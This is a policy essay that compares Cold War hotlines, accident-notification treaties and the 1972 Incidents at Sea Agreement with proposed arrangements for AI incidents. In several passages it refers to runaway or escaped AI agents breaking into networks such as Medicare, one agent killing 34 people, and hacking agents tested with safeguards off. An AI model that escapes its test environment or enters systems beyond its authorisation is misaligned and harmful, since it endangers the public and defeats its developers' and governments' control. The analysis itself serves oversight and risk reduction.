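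Johnson's account was not quite true. He said the planes' sole purpose was to investigate, but the pilots had permission to sink the attackers. He also described a spy ship as an "auxiliary". These inaccuracies didn't matter once the planes had turned back. If the planes had attacked torpedo boats within sight of Egypt, Kosygin would have had a written assurance that they were only going to investigate.

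Only Israel's admission through the attaché changed whom Washington blamed, but the hotline then helped stop a third country from misreading the American response. Even after the admission, many American officials did not believe the attack was an accident. On 9 June Clark Clifford, one of Johnson's advisers, called an accident inconceivable and wanted to treat Israel as the United States would have treated the Arabs or the Soviet Union for the same attack. The note-taker wrote in the margin that the president agreed completely. If a friendly state that confessed within hours was doubted this much, a rival whose AI agent had killed 34 people should expect even more disbelief.

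### Threats on the same line

Two days later, as Israel advanced in Syria, a Soviet ally, Kosygin wrote over the hotline at 8:48 a.m. that Moscow would take necessary actions, "including military", unless the fighting stopped within hours. He warned that this could lead to a clash with the United States and a "grave catastrophe". Thompson checked that the word for "military" was in the Russian original, which he could not have done with a phone call. *Memorandum for the Record* records that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told Saunders he had never heard people in such a meeting speak so quietly.

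Johnson replied at 9:39 that, according to the Israelis, the firing had apparently stopped. Five minutes later Kosygin answered that this was wrong. He said Moscow was in constant contact with Damascus and Israel's offensive was continuing. Johnson had no one in Damascus to ask. Thompson recalled that those in the room thought the Soviet account was probably right, and Helms tried to reach friendly countries that still had embassies open in Damascus. At about the same time, a senior State Department official asked the Israeli ambassador whether the ceasefire claim was true and told him "it had better be", or American credibility with the Russians would suffer.

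Johnson was passing on an interested party's word. A government that relied on its AI developer's denial would be doing the same. The hotline carried the claim and the contradiction in minutes but could not show which was correct. Tension eased when televised Security Council proceedings in New York showed that Israel had accepted whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's General Bull proposed, and when the fighting died down.

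Johnson also sent a signal outside the hotline. He kept his written reply calm but let McNamara turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, after Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the movement to Moscow immediately.

The two governments used the hotline again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. By 24 October, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. That day the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Nixon a letter proposing that their countries send troops together, and warning that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone. Most accounts say that the Soviet ambassador delivered the letter, so it probably did not travel over the hotline. Nixon's advisers put American forces around the world on higher alert that night, before their reply had reached Moscow. They understood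 the threat but could not tell whether Brezhnev would carry it out. A faster line does not resolve that kind of doubt, and may add to the pressure by delivering the threat sooner.

### Do hotlines prevent wars?

The State Department says that the line "has proved its worth", but its evidence is limited to the wars of 1967 and 1973 and the fact that both governments kept paying to modernise the system. The upgrades show that both thought the line worth having, but they are weaker evidence of how much good it did, since even a small benefit would justify such a cheap system.

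Nobody can know how the crises in which the hotline was used would have ended without it. The Cuban crisis, when messages took eleven hours, and the 1967 crisis, when they took minutes, both ended without war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so comparing them doesn't show that faster messages helped. Leaders are also more likely to use a hotline when they want to avoid a war, so even if crises with hotline messages ended better than others, that might reflect the leaders' intentions more than the hotline.

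A leader can use a hotline to deceive. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the line, and Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited them in. Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. Carter did not believe Brezhnev, so the lie did little damage. After the break-ins of 2026, a false story about a runaway AI test could be harder to dismiss.

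Deliberate delay is harder to recognise. On 6 June 1967 Johnson asked Kosygin to support a ceasefire with a withdrawal to the old armistice lines. Kosygin took eight hours to reply, and the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows his answer leaving Moscow at 6:07 p.m. Washington time. In those hours the Soviet delegate in New York had agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies, and the Americans quickly took advantage of it. Thompson put this down to poor communication on the Soviet side, not to stalling. But while Washington was waiting, confusion in Moscow would have looked much the same as stalling. A government can also decline to answer at all, as American officials have found with China.

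*Call me, maybe?* (Christian Ruhl, 2023), a study for Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, considers hotlines as a way to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. If a hotline costs a few million dollars a year, it only has to remove a very small chance of nuclear war to be worth the money, so a donor doesn't need proof that hotlines work. A hotline may also help when efforts to prevent a crisis have failed. I would put limited weight on this reasoning alone, because it supports almost any cheap precaution. It is a good reason to have a hotline, but it doesn't do much to show that a hotline is better than an investigator who could check the messages sent over it.

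### CATALINK

The Washington–Moscow line connects only two capitals. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many of the 36 possible pairs have no direct line between their leaders. No existing line connects more than two nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) argues that a conflict today would probably involve more than two such states. The institute, an American non-profit, wants all nine to share a last-resort system called CATALINK, an idea that came out of meetings it held at Stanford University in 2019.

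The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes a system with three parts. A leader sends a message from a device called the puck, and a component called the broker chooses its route. The message then travels over a permanently active network of relays, which uses several kinds of channel so that messages can still get through if some fail. The designers expect failures because the communications that control nuclear forces are among the first targets in a major war.

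One objection is that governments already have hotlines. The institute replies that CATALINK would supplement them, which is a fair answer for pairs of countries that have none. Trust is a harder problem, because Russia or China would have to put a device designed by an American organisation next to its head of government, and Western governments have supported the work, including [Switzerland's foreign ministry](#).

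The Institute for Security and Technology's *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (2024) acknowledges that Swiss support. The designers' answer is what the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) calls "radical simplicity." A device with as few components as possible has fewer places to hide a flaw and is easier for each government's engineers to inspect. In 1963 the two sides did something similar by exchanging teletype machines and making their own keys.

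The European Leadership Network, which has promoted CATALINK with the institute, says the system is past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. The institute was still advocating it in May 2026. Better engineering cannot make a leader answer, and the institute's requirements of security, trust and resilience apply to the system, not its users.

A network that survives damage would be valuable in an AI incident if a runaway agent had disabled ordinary networks. It would suit a short message like Johnson's about the *Saratoga*'s planes, but server logs and account records would need a channel with more capacity.

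## Duties to report accidents, from nuclear weapons to cyber attacks

Unlike the 1963 hotline, a notification duty specifies in advance which events a state must report and to whom. If another government detects such an event but receives no report, it can ask why the state broke its promise.

### The 1971 accidents agreement

Early in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, American and Soviet negotiators found that both sides worried about accidental nuclear war. They set up two working groups: one to plan improvements to the hotline, and another that drafted the nine short articles the two governments signed on 30 September 1971. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the full text.

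Article 1 commits each country to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons and to improve them "as it deems necessary", but neither country can inspect the other's safeguards.

Under Article 2, each country must notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also immediately try to disarm or destroy it before it does damage. The phrase "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" is probably the closest treaty wording to a description of an AI system acting without orders. The word "unexplained" is especially useful because it lets a government report an incident before it knows the cause and without admitting fault. If states had to report only accidents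 they understood, they would have a reason to wait, as OpenAI did for 30 days while it validated the facts of the Medicare break-in.

Article 3 applies to the side that may be under attack. Each country must tell the other when its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or when it sees signs of interference with that system or its communications, if this could create a risk of war between them. The article already covers some AI incidents. If an AI agent got into the American missile-warning network and caused that kind of risk, the United States would have to tell Russia, whoever had sent the agent. It would not have to tell China, which is not a party to the agreement.

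Article 4 requires each country to give the other advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that is less likely to be misinterpreted, and allows it to offer or request information. Article 6 requires urgent messages to go over the hotline and lets the two sides choose the channel for other messages. The remaining articles provide for consultations and state that the agreement takes effect on signature and has no expiry date.

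The state that must report an incident also decides whether it is serious enough to report. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet warning system mistakenly detected five American missile launches and a single officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. Article 3 arguably covered the incident, but Moscow kept it secret, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Soviet lawyers could have argued that a false alarm recognised within minutes created no risk of war, but they never had to, because Washington did not know about the alarm. The other side could notice an unreported missile launch, because each side's satellites can detect the other's rockets taking off.

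### Chernobyl

The 1971 agreement bound only two countries and did not cover power stations. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, Moscow had no clear treaty duty to warn its neighbours and did not warn them.

On the morning of 28 April 1986, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, discovered radioactive contamination. They could not find the source and at first had to assume it was their own plant. Managers sent away about 800 people, according to the Kyiv Post. An hour-by-hour log published by the nuclear archive Laka shows the electricity system preparing for a shutdown at Forsmark. At 3 p.m. the other Nordic nuclear plants were also taking measurements, and an entry at 5:15 p.m. records radioactive material on the ground that had not come from the plant.

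Readings elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland helped to rule out Forsmark as the source, and weather data showed that the wind had carried the radioactive material from the east. The Swedish embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. They denied it, and did not confirm it when the embassy asked again that afternoon. A Swede involved in the inquiry, whom the Kyiv Post names as Persson, remembered fearing that he was wrong and had caused a political crisis. After six hours of denials, as Time reported, a Soviet television newsreader read out a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m., about 68 hours after the explosion.

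The Soviet admission confirmed what the Swedes had largely worked out within a day. Fallout drifts with the wind, its composition shows that it came from a reactor, and reactors do not move. Moscow's denials delayed protective measures and damaged its credibility, but they could not have kept the blame on Forsmark for long.

Governments agreed on a treaty within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the agency's members adopted it at a special session in late September, and that it came into force on 27 October, after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had given the three consents it needed. The convention covers accidents whose radioactive release crosses or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. *ITS No. 19 of 1991*, the text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs,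 lists the facilities and activities concerned, from reactors "wherever located" to radioisotopes that power spacecraft. The state responsible must notify any state that is or may be physically affected "forthwith", directly or through the agency. Each party also names a contact point available around the clock.

The convention applies to private operators as well as governments. A state must report an accident even when a company owns the reactor, so in practice it has to make sure the company tells it about accidents.

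Countries do not always report accidents, even when they have a duty to. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible and no country reported an accident. Other governments could still tell from the measurements that someone had probably broken the rules.

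### The centres that send routine notices

In 1983 a group led by American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would monitor around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. Officials there would also have discussed nuclear doctrine and stayed in contact during a nuclear terrorist threat. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to give the centres a much narrower role. The Americans had suggested a range of roles, according to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, but the Soviet side insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters.

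The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. Their original list of notices had two entries, both for missile launches, and did not include accident reports under Article 2 of the 1971 agreement. Either side could send other messages as a gesture of good will. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that the centers were not meant to manage crises or replace the hotline.

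The first link was a fax connection over two satellites. Each side wrote in its own language, and they agreed in advance on the content and format of every kind of notice. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) describes a 24-hour watch of diplomats, civil servants and technicians. They use procedure manuals and software that helps with translation, according to the department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that the agreed formats in effect authorise the notices in advance, so staff don't need a minister's approval to send one. A hotline message, by contrast, requires a leader to decide to write it.

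The staff test the line every two hours. The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and from 2017 to 2022 the American centre sent or received 12,892 notices under that treaty alone. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, and the treaty has since expired. The regular line tests and notices of ballistic missile launches continued after the suspension, when the two governments had little other contact.

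Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that all this traffic does not show that the centres have made war less likely. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she had reasons to think well of the centres. But regular traffic does give both staffs practice, and they notice within hours if the other side stops sending messages.

### The Norwegian rocket

Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket in January 1995. The notice did not reach the defence ministry or the crews of the Russian early-warning radars, and nobody has established why. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert when the radars picked up the rocket, and for several minutes he and his commanders considered activating the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Other specialists doubt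 that the incident came so close to disaster.

Norway had reported the right event, early enough, to a recipient both sides had accepted, but the failure happened inside the Russian government. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre, which is part of the defence ministry. That seems likely, although someone at the centre would still have had to pass it to the radar crews. Australia's cyber agency lost five days to a similar problem in 2026, when a message about the Medicare break-in went to a public mailbox.

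The same paper contrasts the rocket with 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Moscow through the risk reduction centre that the alert level was higher and that this was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required the message, and it was easy to believe because people around the world had watched the attacks on television. A government explaining that its runaway AI had caused a blackout would have no such footage to support its account.

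### Three channels for cyber incidents

Presidents Obama and Putin extended this system to cyber attacks in June 2013. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three channels at different levels of government. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that appeared to come from the other's territory. The risk reduction centres would carry formal questions about incidents of national concern. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line.

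The split makes sense for AI incidents too, because analysts comparing server logs and officials trying to prevent retaliation need different things. But the arrangement mostly let the two countries ask each other questions. Neither promised to report its own operations or to answer within a certain time.

The United States first used the risk reduction link for a cyber incident in October 2016, after hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic National Committee and others had published them. CIA director John Brennan had already warned the head of Russia's security service on 4 August, and Obama had confronted Putin in China on 5 September. Both Russians denied everything, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*.

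On 7 October the American government publicly blamed Russia's government for the email thefts. Someone had also been scanning and probing state election systems, mostly from servers that a Russian company operated, but officials said they could not yet attribute this to the Russian government. The 2013 arrangement was meant to settle this kind of doubt.

The message was sent on 31 October, eight days before the election. Its first part alluded to the public statement of 7 October and to the scanning. It also warned, according to an American official quoted by NBC Philadelphia: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The link carries emails and attachments, although reporters called it a "red phone". The Wiener Zeitung column *In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente* adds that officials used a crisis-communication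 template. Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, did not see the message as an escalation. She told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it answered a frequent Russian complaint that the Americans were bypassing official channels.

The committee knows of eight messages, four from each side, and considered only three substantive. The Americans sent the first message and later some technical information about the attacks. Russia replied that it had no connection with the activity and had also been a victim of some of it. Like B's denial in the hospital example, the reply did not change whom the other side blamed.

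The warnings may have changed what Russia did, but nobody could tell at the time. Rice said she had seen no sign of new hacking before the election, and some of her colleagues believed that the president's earlier warning had deterred Moscow from tampering with the vote. Later evidence showed that Russian military intelligence had looked for weaknesses in county election websites in October. Days before the vote, it also sent more than 100 emails carrying malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russian activity.

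The two governments still disagree about what the messages contained. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov claimed in December 2019 that Russia had repeatedly asked for facts and got "zero response" (U.S. State Department, *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov*, 2019). That conflicts with the committee's finding that the Americans sent technical data, unless Lavrov meant proof of who was behind the attacks. He offered to publish the correspondence, but U.S. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo rejected the idea, according to RFE/RL. The 1987 agreement keeps messages between the centres confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, so neither side can easily disprove the other's account of them. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by letting a neutral body hold a copy.

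The American centre's figures for 2017 to 2022 include 26 cyber notices, compared with the 12,892 under New START. Some of the 26 were not between the United States and Russia, because the centre also exchanges cyber notices with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It first used that system to report on the SolarWinds hack of American government networks and companies in 2020. More than 26 cyber incidents in those six years were certainly worth asking about. New START required notices and defined them precisely, while the cyber arrangement let each government decide when to send a question.

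### The UN's list of contacts

Most countries have no dedicated hotline with any other country for cyber incidents. UN members agreed in 2023 to set up a worldwide directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024 under the UN's disarmament office. Each government can name a diplomat and a technical expert, so that officials elsewhere know whom to contact about an attack that seems to come from its territory. The office periodically tests whether the contacts respond. More than 100 countries had joined by 2025. In July of that year, UN members agreed to continue their work on cyber security in a permanent forum.

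The directory lists whom to contact about an incident, but joining is voluntary and members do not have to report incidents. Only governments can use it, so OpenAI could not have used it to find the right person in Canberra. The American government could have, if OpenAI had first told it about the Medicare break-in.

### Why an AI accident is harder to report

The 1986 convention depends on facts that may be unclear in an AI incident. Everybody knows where a reactor is and which country regulates it, and neighbouring countries can measure a leak. In the hospital example, the model came from A and the server stood in B, so each government could assume that the other would report to C. The simplest remedy is to make both report what they know, since two overlapping notices do much less harm than none. The duty would have to cover companies under each government's jurisdiction, as the nuclear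 convention does, because governments run few of the most capable models themselves.

C may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. The earlier estimate of 70% suspicion after silence was based on 60% of innocent governments reporting early under a duty. If most developers are as slow as OpenAI was to discover the Medicare break-in, that share may stay at 10% even with the duty, and silence should leave C's suspicion at only 51%. If C still assumes 60%, it will be far too suspicious of an innocent government that stays silent. An AI reporting duty could therefore make misattribution more likely in its first years, until developers detect incidents quickly enough for governments to meet the duty. One safeguard is to count a holding reply, such as "we are asking our companies", as compliance for a fixed number of days.

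Each of the main duties of 1971 has a plausible AI version:

| 1971 agreement | AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: guard against unauthorised use | Keep agents inside their test environments | Private companies run most of the tests |
| Article 2: report an accident and disable the weapon | Report an escaped agent and shut it down | The developer may not know, or may not control every copy |
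| Article 3: report interference with warning systems | Report an unexplained agent in a military or other critical network | The report shows a suspect what the victim can detect |
| Article 4: announce missile launches | Announce especially risky tests | The notice reveals what a developer is working on |
| Article 5: ask about unexplained incidents | Ask whether a domestic developer recognises the agent | Officials need the power to get an answer from companies |

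The Article 4 version is the least familiar and might be the most useful. If Washington had told other governments in early July 2026 that an American company was testing hacking agents with some safeguards off, a foreign victim would have known whom to ask. The notice could not list likely victims, because an escaped agent, unlike a rocket, doesn't follow a planned path. It could give the dates, some technical marks for recognising the agents, and a phone number staffed day and night. As in Norway's case, the information would be of little use unless it reached the people watching the networks. A hostile state could also announce a test as cover for an attack, so a notice should never count as proof of an accident.

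If states must report only AI incidents that could lead to war, the channel will go unused for years, and its staff will be out of practice when they need it. A lower threshold, such as any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a foreign network, would produce regular traffic like that between the risk reduction centres. But it would also force companies to reveal embarrassing failures to foreign governments, some of which would use the reports to look for weaknesses. A workable compromise might be to require a short notice of every such entry, with the date, the type of system and a contact, and a fuller report only if an essential service fails or someone is hurt.

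## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and a version for autonomous systems

In 1972 the American and Soviet governments agreed on rules of conduct for naval ships and aircraft that met at sea. The rules were meant to make incidents rarer, whereas the 1971 accidents agreement had mainly required reports. Researchers have since proposed a similar agreement for military drones and other autonomous systems.

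### Collisions and mock attacks

By the mid-1960s, American and Soviet crews were aiming weapons at passing ships, shining searchlights onto their bridges and steering straight at each other to see who would turn away first. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the American aircraft carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea on 25 May 1968, then crashed on the next one, killing everyone on board. Soviet warships had also collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan, after it moved to stop them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*.

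In these encounters, each navy knew whose ships and planes it was facing but could misjudge what their crews intended. A bomber flying low towards a carrier looks much the same whether its pilot is practising or attacking. When a bomber crashes beside a carrier, the bomber's government may wonder whether the carrier shot it down.

The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The historian David Winkler attributes the incidents to the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban missile crisis. A review of one of his books from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, concludes that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. William D. Smith writes in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political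 attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

### What the agreement requires

The agreement requires commanders to strictly follow the international collision regulations, the traffic rules for all ships, and adds rules for military encounters. Ships must not hinder the other side's formations and must keep well clear of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may spy on another, but it must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.

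Under the agreement, neither side may simulate an attack on the other's ships or aircraft. Ships may not launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Ships that manoeuvre in sight of each other must use recognised international signals, or others the two navies have agreed on, so that a captain can announce a turn before making it.

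According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also normally gives three to five days' notice of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy in the other's capital, and meet every year to review how the agreement is working. The first meeting of a joint committee led to a protocol, signed in May 1973, that also bans simulated attacks on non-military ships.

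The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to the fact that naval officers, not career diplomats, ran it. An officer who has commanded a ship can tell from a chart whether a turn was clumsy or threatening. He can also expect to face the same colleagues next year. But no outsider investigates disputed cases, so if the two navies give different accounts, they may go on disagreeing.

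The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships or aircraft. The Soviet delegation asked for one in the first round of talks, and the Americans refused because it would have restricted where they could operate. A captain therefore has to judge what counts as "well clear". The agreement also does not limit how many ships either side has, how it arms them or where it sends them.

In 1989 the two governments added an agreement on dangerous military activities, which *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* studies alongside the 1972 one. The new agreement covered their armed forces more broadly and barred each side from interfering with the other's command and control networks in ways that could cause injury or damage. That rule is an early precedent for limits on software, though it applied only to the two countries' armed forces.

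### Did incidents become rarer?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the numbers from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. In 1985 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Lehman was in a good position to know, but he was praising an agreement that his own service ran.

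Even if the numbers are right, the agreement may not have caused all of the fall. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving in the early 1970s, and both governments may have told their captains to behave better anyway. Governments also tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, when some improvement is likely even without an agreement. Captains who knew that a yearly meeting would discuss their reports might also have reported more incidents, or fewer, which would have changed the count.

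The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 offers better evidence than the yearly totals. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo says the two navies had no serious incidents, partly because of the agreement. Good relations can hardly explain this, since Washington put its forces on higher alert during the war. But this was a single crisis, and both navies had other obvious reasons to be careful.

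CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks it lowered the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly". Both can be right, because few major wars have started with an accident at sea. If one incident in 10,000 led to war (an invented figure), a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 would cut the yearly risk of war from about 1% to 0.4%. The benefit would be smaller if the agreement mostly prevented milder incidents.

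### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* off the Crimea, causing minor damage to the *Yorktown*. The American ships were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge its rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. The same two ships had made a similar passage in March 1986 and left after about two hours.

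Shugart counts the collisions as a violation of the 1972 agreement. A Soviet lawyer might have disagreed, because the agreement's full title refers to incidents "on and over the high seas" and Moscow did not consider these waters high seas. Either way, the Soviet captains were doing what their government wanted. Better signals or manoeuvring rules could not have helped, because neither side had misunderstood the other.

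The two governments settled the legal dispute in September 1989 by declaring that all warships have a right to pass peacefully through another country's territorial sea, known as innocent passage, without giving notice or asking permission. The collisions had exposed a disagreement that the yearly naval meetings had no power to resolve. For AI, this suggests that a rule against entering hospital networks might prevent careless intrusions but would do little about intrusions ordered by a government.

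Shugart gives a more hopeful example from the Himalayas. India and China had agreements restricting weapons along their disputed border. These did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms, so the agreements may have kept the death toll down.

### The weaker US–China agreements

The United States and China have three partial equivalents of the 1972 agreement. The oldest, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, set up meetings about safety at sea but contained no detailed rules.

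Those meetings had an early test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island. China held the American crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The special meeting under the 1998 agreement took place in September, five months after the collision. It was too late to affect the crisis, but it could still help the two militaries avoid another collision.

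In 2014 China and the United States were among 21 countries that accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary code covering safe manoeuvres and signals for naval ships and aircraft. China had opposed earlier versions because it worried that the code might become legally binding. Later that year, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters that refers to the code.

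These documents contain many of the same rules as the 1972 agreement, and the two navies practised the code together in December 2014. Yet dangerous encounters have continued, including a near-collision in the South China Sea in 2018 and a Chinese warship's close pass in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. According to Shugart, Beijing tends to treat military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour, so it may withdraw them when relations are worst. The two countries' military phone lines have had the same problem.

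The two countries also disagree about what American forces may do off the Chinese coast. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls fishing and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the shore. The United States says foreign militaries may gather intelligence there without permission, but China considers such activity hostile. After a close encounter, American officers want to discuss how the Chinese pilot flew, while Chinese officers want to discuss why the American plane was there.

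### Should they sign a full agreement?

Supporters of a full US–China incidents at sea agreement include McVadon and Admiral Timothy Keating, who endorsed the idea in 2007, shortly before taking command of American forces in the Pacific. They argue that the two countries now have the same kind of dangerous encounters that the Americans and Soviets had in the 1960s. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* makes the same comparison. There has been some interest in China too. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

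Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who advised the Pentagon during the negotiations for the 1998 agreement, thinks a full agreement would be a mistake. He argues that it would raise the Chinese navy's status by treating it as an equal, and that Beijing would use the talks to demand a minimum distance that kept American surveillance away. In 2011, Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, saw no need for special rules because the ordinary collision regulations already applied to everyone.

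Pedrozo's argument about status is weaker now than when he made it. He compared eleven American aircraft carriers with none in China, which has since built several and has more warships than the United States. Washington and Moscow disagreed about innocent passage until 1989, 17 years into the 1972 agreement, which also weakens his claim that it worked because they had similar views of the law of the sea. His worry about a minimum distance is more convincing, because the Soviets did ask for one.

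Pedrozo's best argument is that a navy-to-navy agreement binds only navies, while most of the recent trouble, he says, came from Chinese maritime agencies and civilian boats. In March 2009 two cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency stop. Three Chinese government vessels also took part, and Pedrozo says they directed the cargo ships. An AI agreement between two militaries would have a much bigger gap, since private companies train and test most of the capable agents.

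### The autonomous incidents proposal

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), mainly with military drones in the air and at sea in mind. Human crews told to defend a territorial claim without starting a war will understand roughly what their commanders mean. A machine follows its programming even when the situation has changed, so even without a malfunction it may do something its commander would never have wanted. The other side will have trouble telling whether anyone intended it.

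A version of the 1972 agreement for autonomous systems would set rules for how those systems behave when they meet other countries' forces. It could also require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas, and let their militaries consult each other, perhaps over a hotline. Separately, Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking machines to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of certain areas.

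They argue that such rules are easier to check than limits on the software itself, because other countries can see whether a drone keeps its distance but can't see its code. Ideally, a state would also have little to gain by breaking the rules. A country could announce, for example, that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always fire back. If every country did the same, none would have a reason to start shooting. This could fail if a sensor is faulty, because a ship that wrongly detects an attack would fire at someone who had done nothing.

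Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that rules break down when following them puts a side at too great a disadvantage. The old law on capturing merchant ships required attackers to follow procedures that protected the ships' crews. In the First World War, submarines could comply only by surfacing, which made them easy targets, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore whether the proposed agreement was feasible. After a workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than in all the time before. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an article which argued that the time was right, because militaries could already use the technology but its final form was still open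 to influence.

Shugart's 2024 report turned the idea into three steps for the United States and China. The United States would first declare rules for its own uncrewed systems, together with allies that had accepted the 2014 code. It would then negotiate minimal changes to the existing agreements with China, and finally seek more detailed rules. These could include radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could contact uncrewed ones, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, and a promise not to blind their navigation sensors.

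Part of this work is closing gaps. The 1972 agreement, for example, does not mention uncrewed aircraft. But Shugart doubts that rules would have prevented the Russian fighter's collision with an American drone in 2023, because a state that wants to interfere with a drone can break them. He also wants either side to be able to suspend most of the rules at any time. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but a government could suspend those rules at the start of the crisis they were meant for.

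By 2026 Horowitz had spent two years as a senior Pentagon official, and he described the agreement more modestly, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. He expects it to work best in peacetime. He also points out that it is hard to show that an incident involving software was an accident, which is the problem C's government faces in the hospital example.

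### From drones to software agents

The published versions cover military platforms, which other countries can usually see. Shugart lists what a rival could and could not verify about an uncrewed system. The drone column below follows his list, and the last column applies the same questions to an agent in a computer network.

| Can the other side check... | Drone | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| where it is and what it is doing? | Usually, with radar or cameras | Only where the victim keeps good records |
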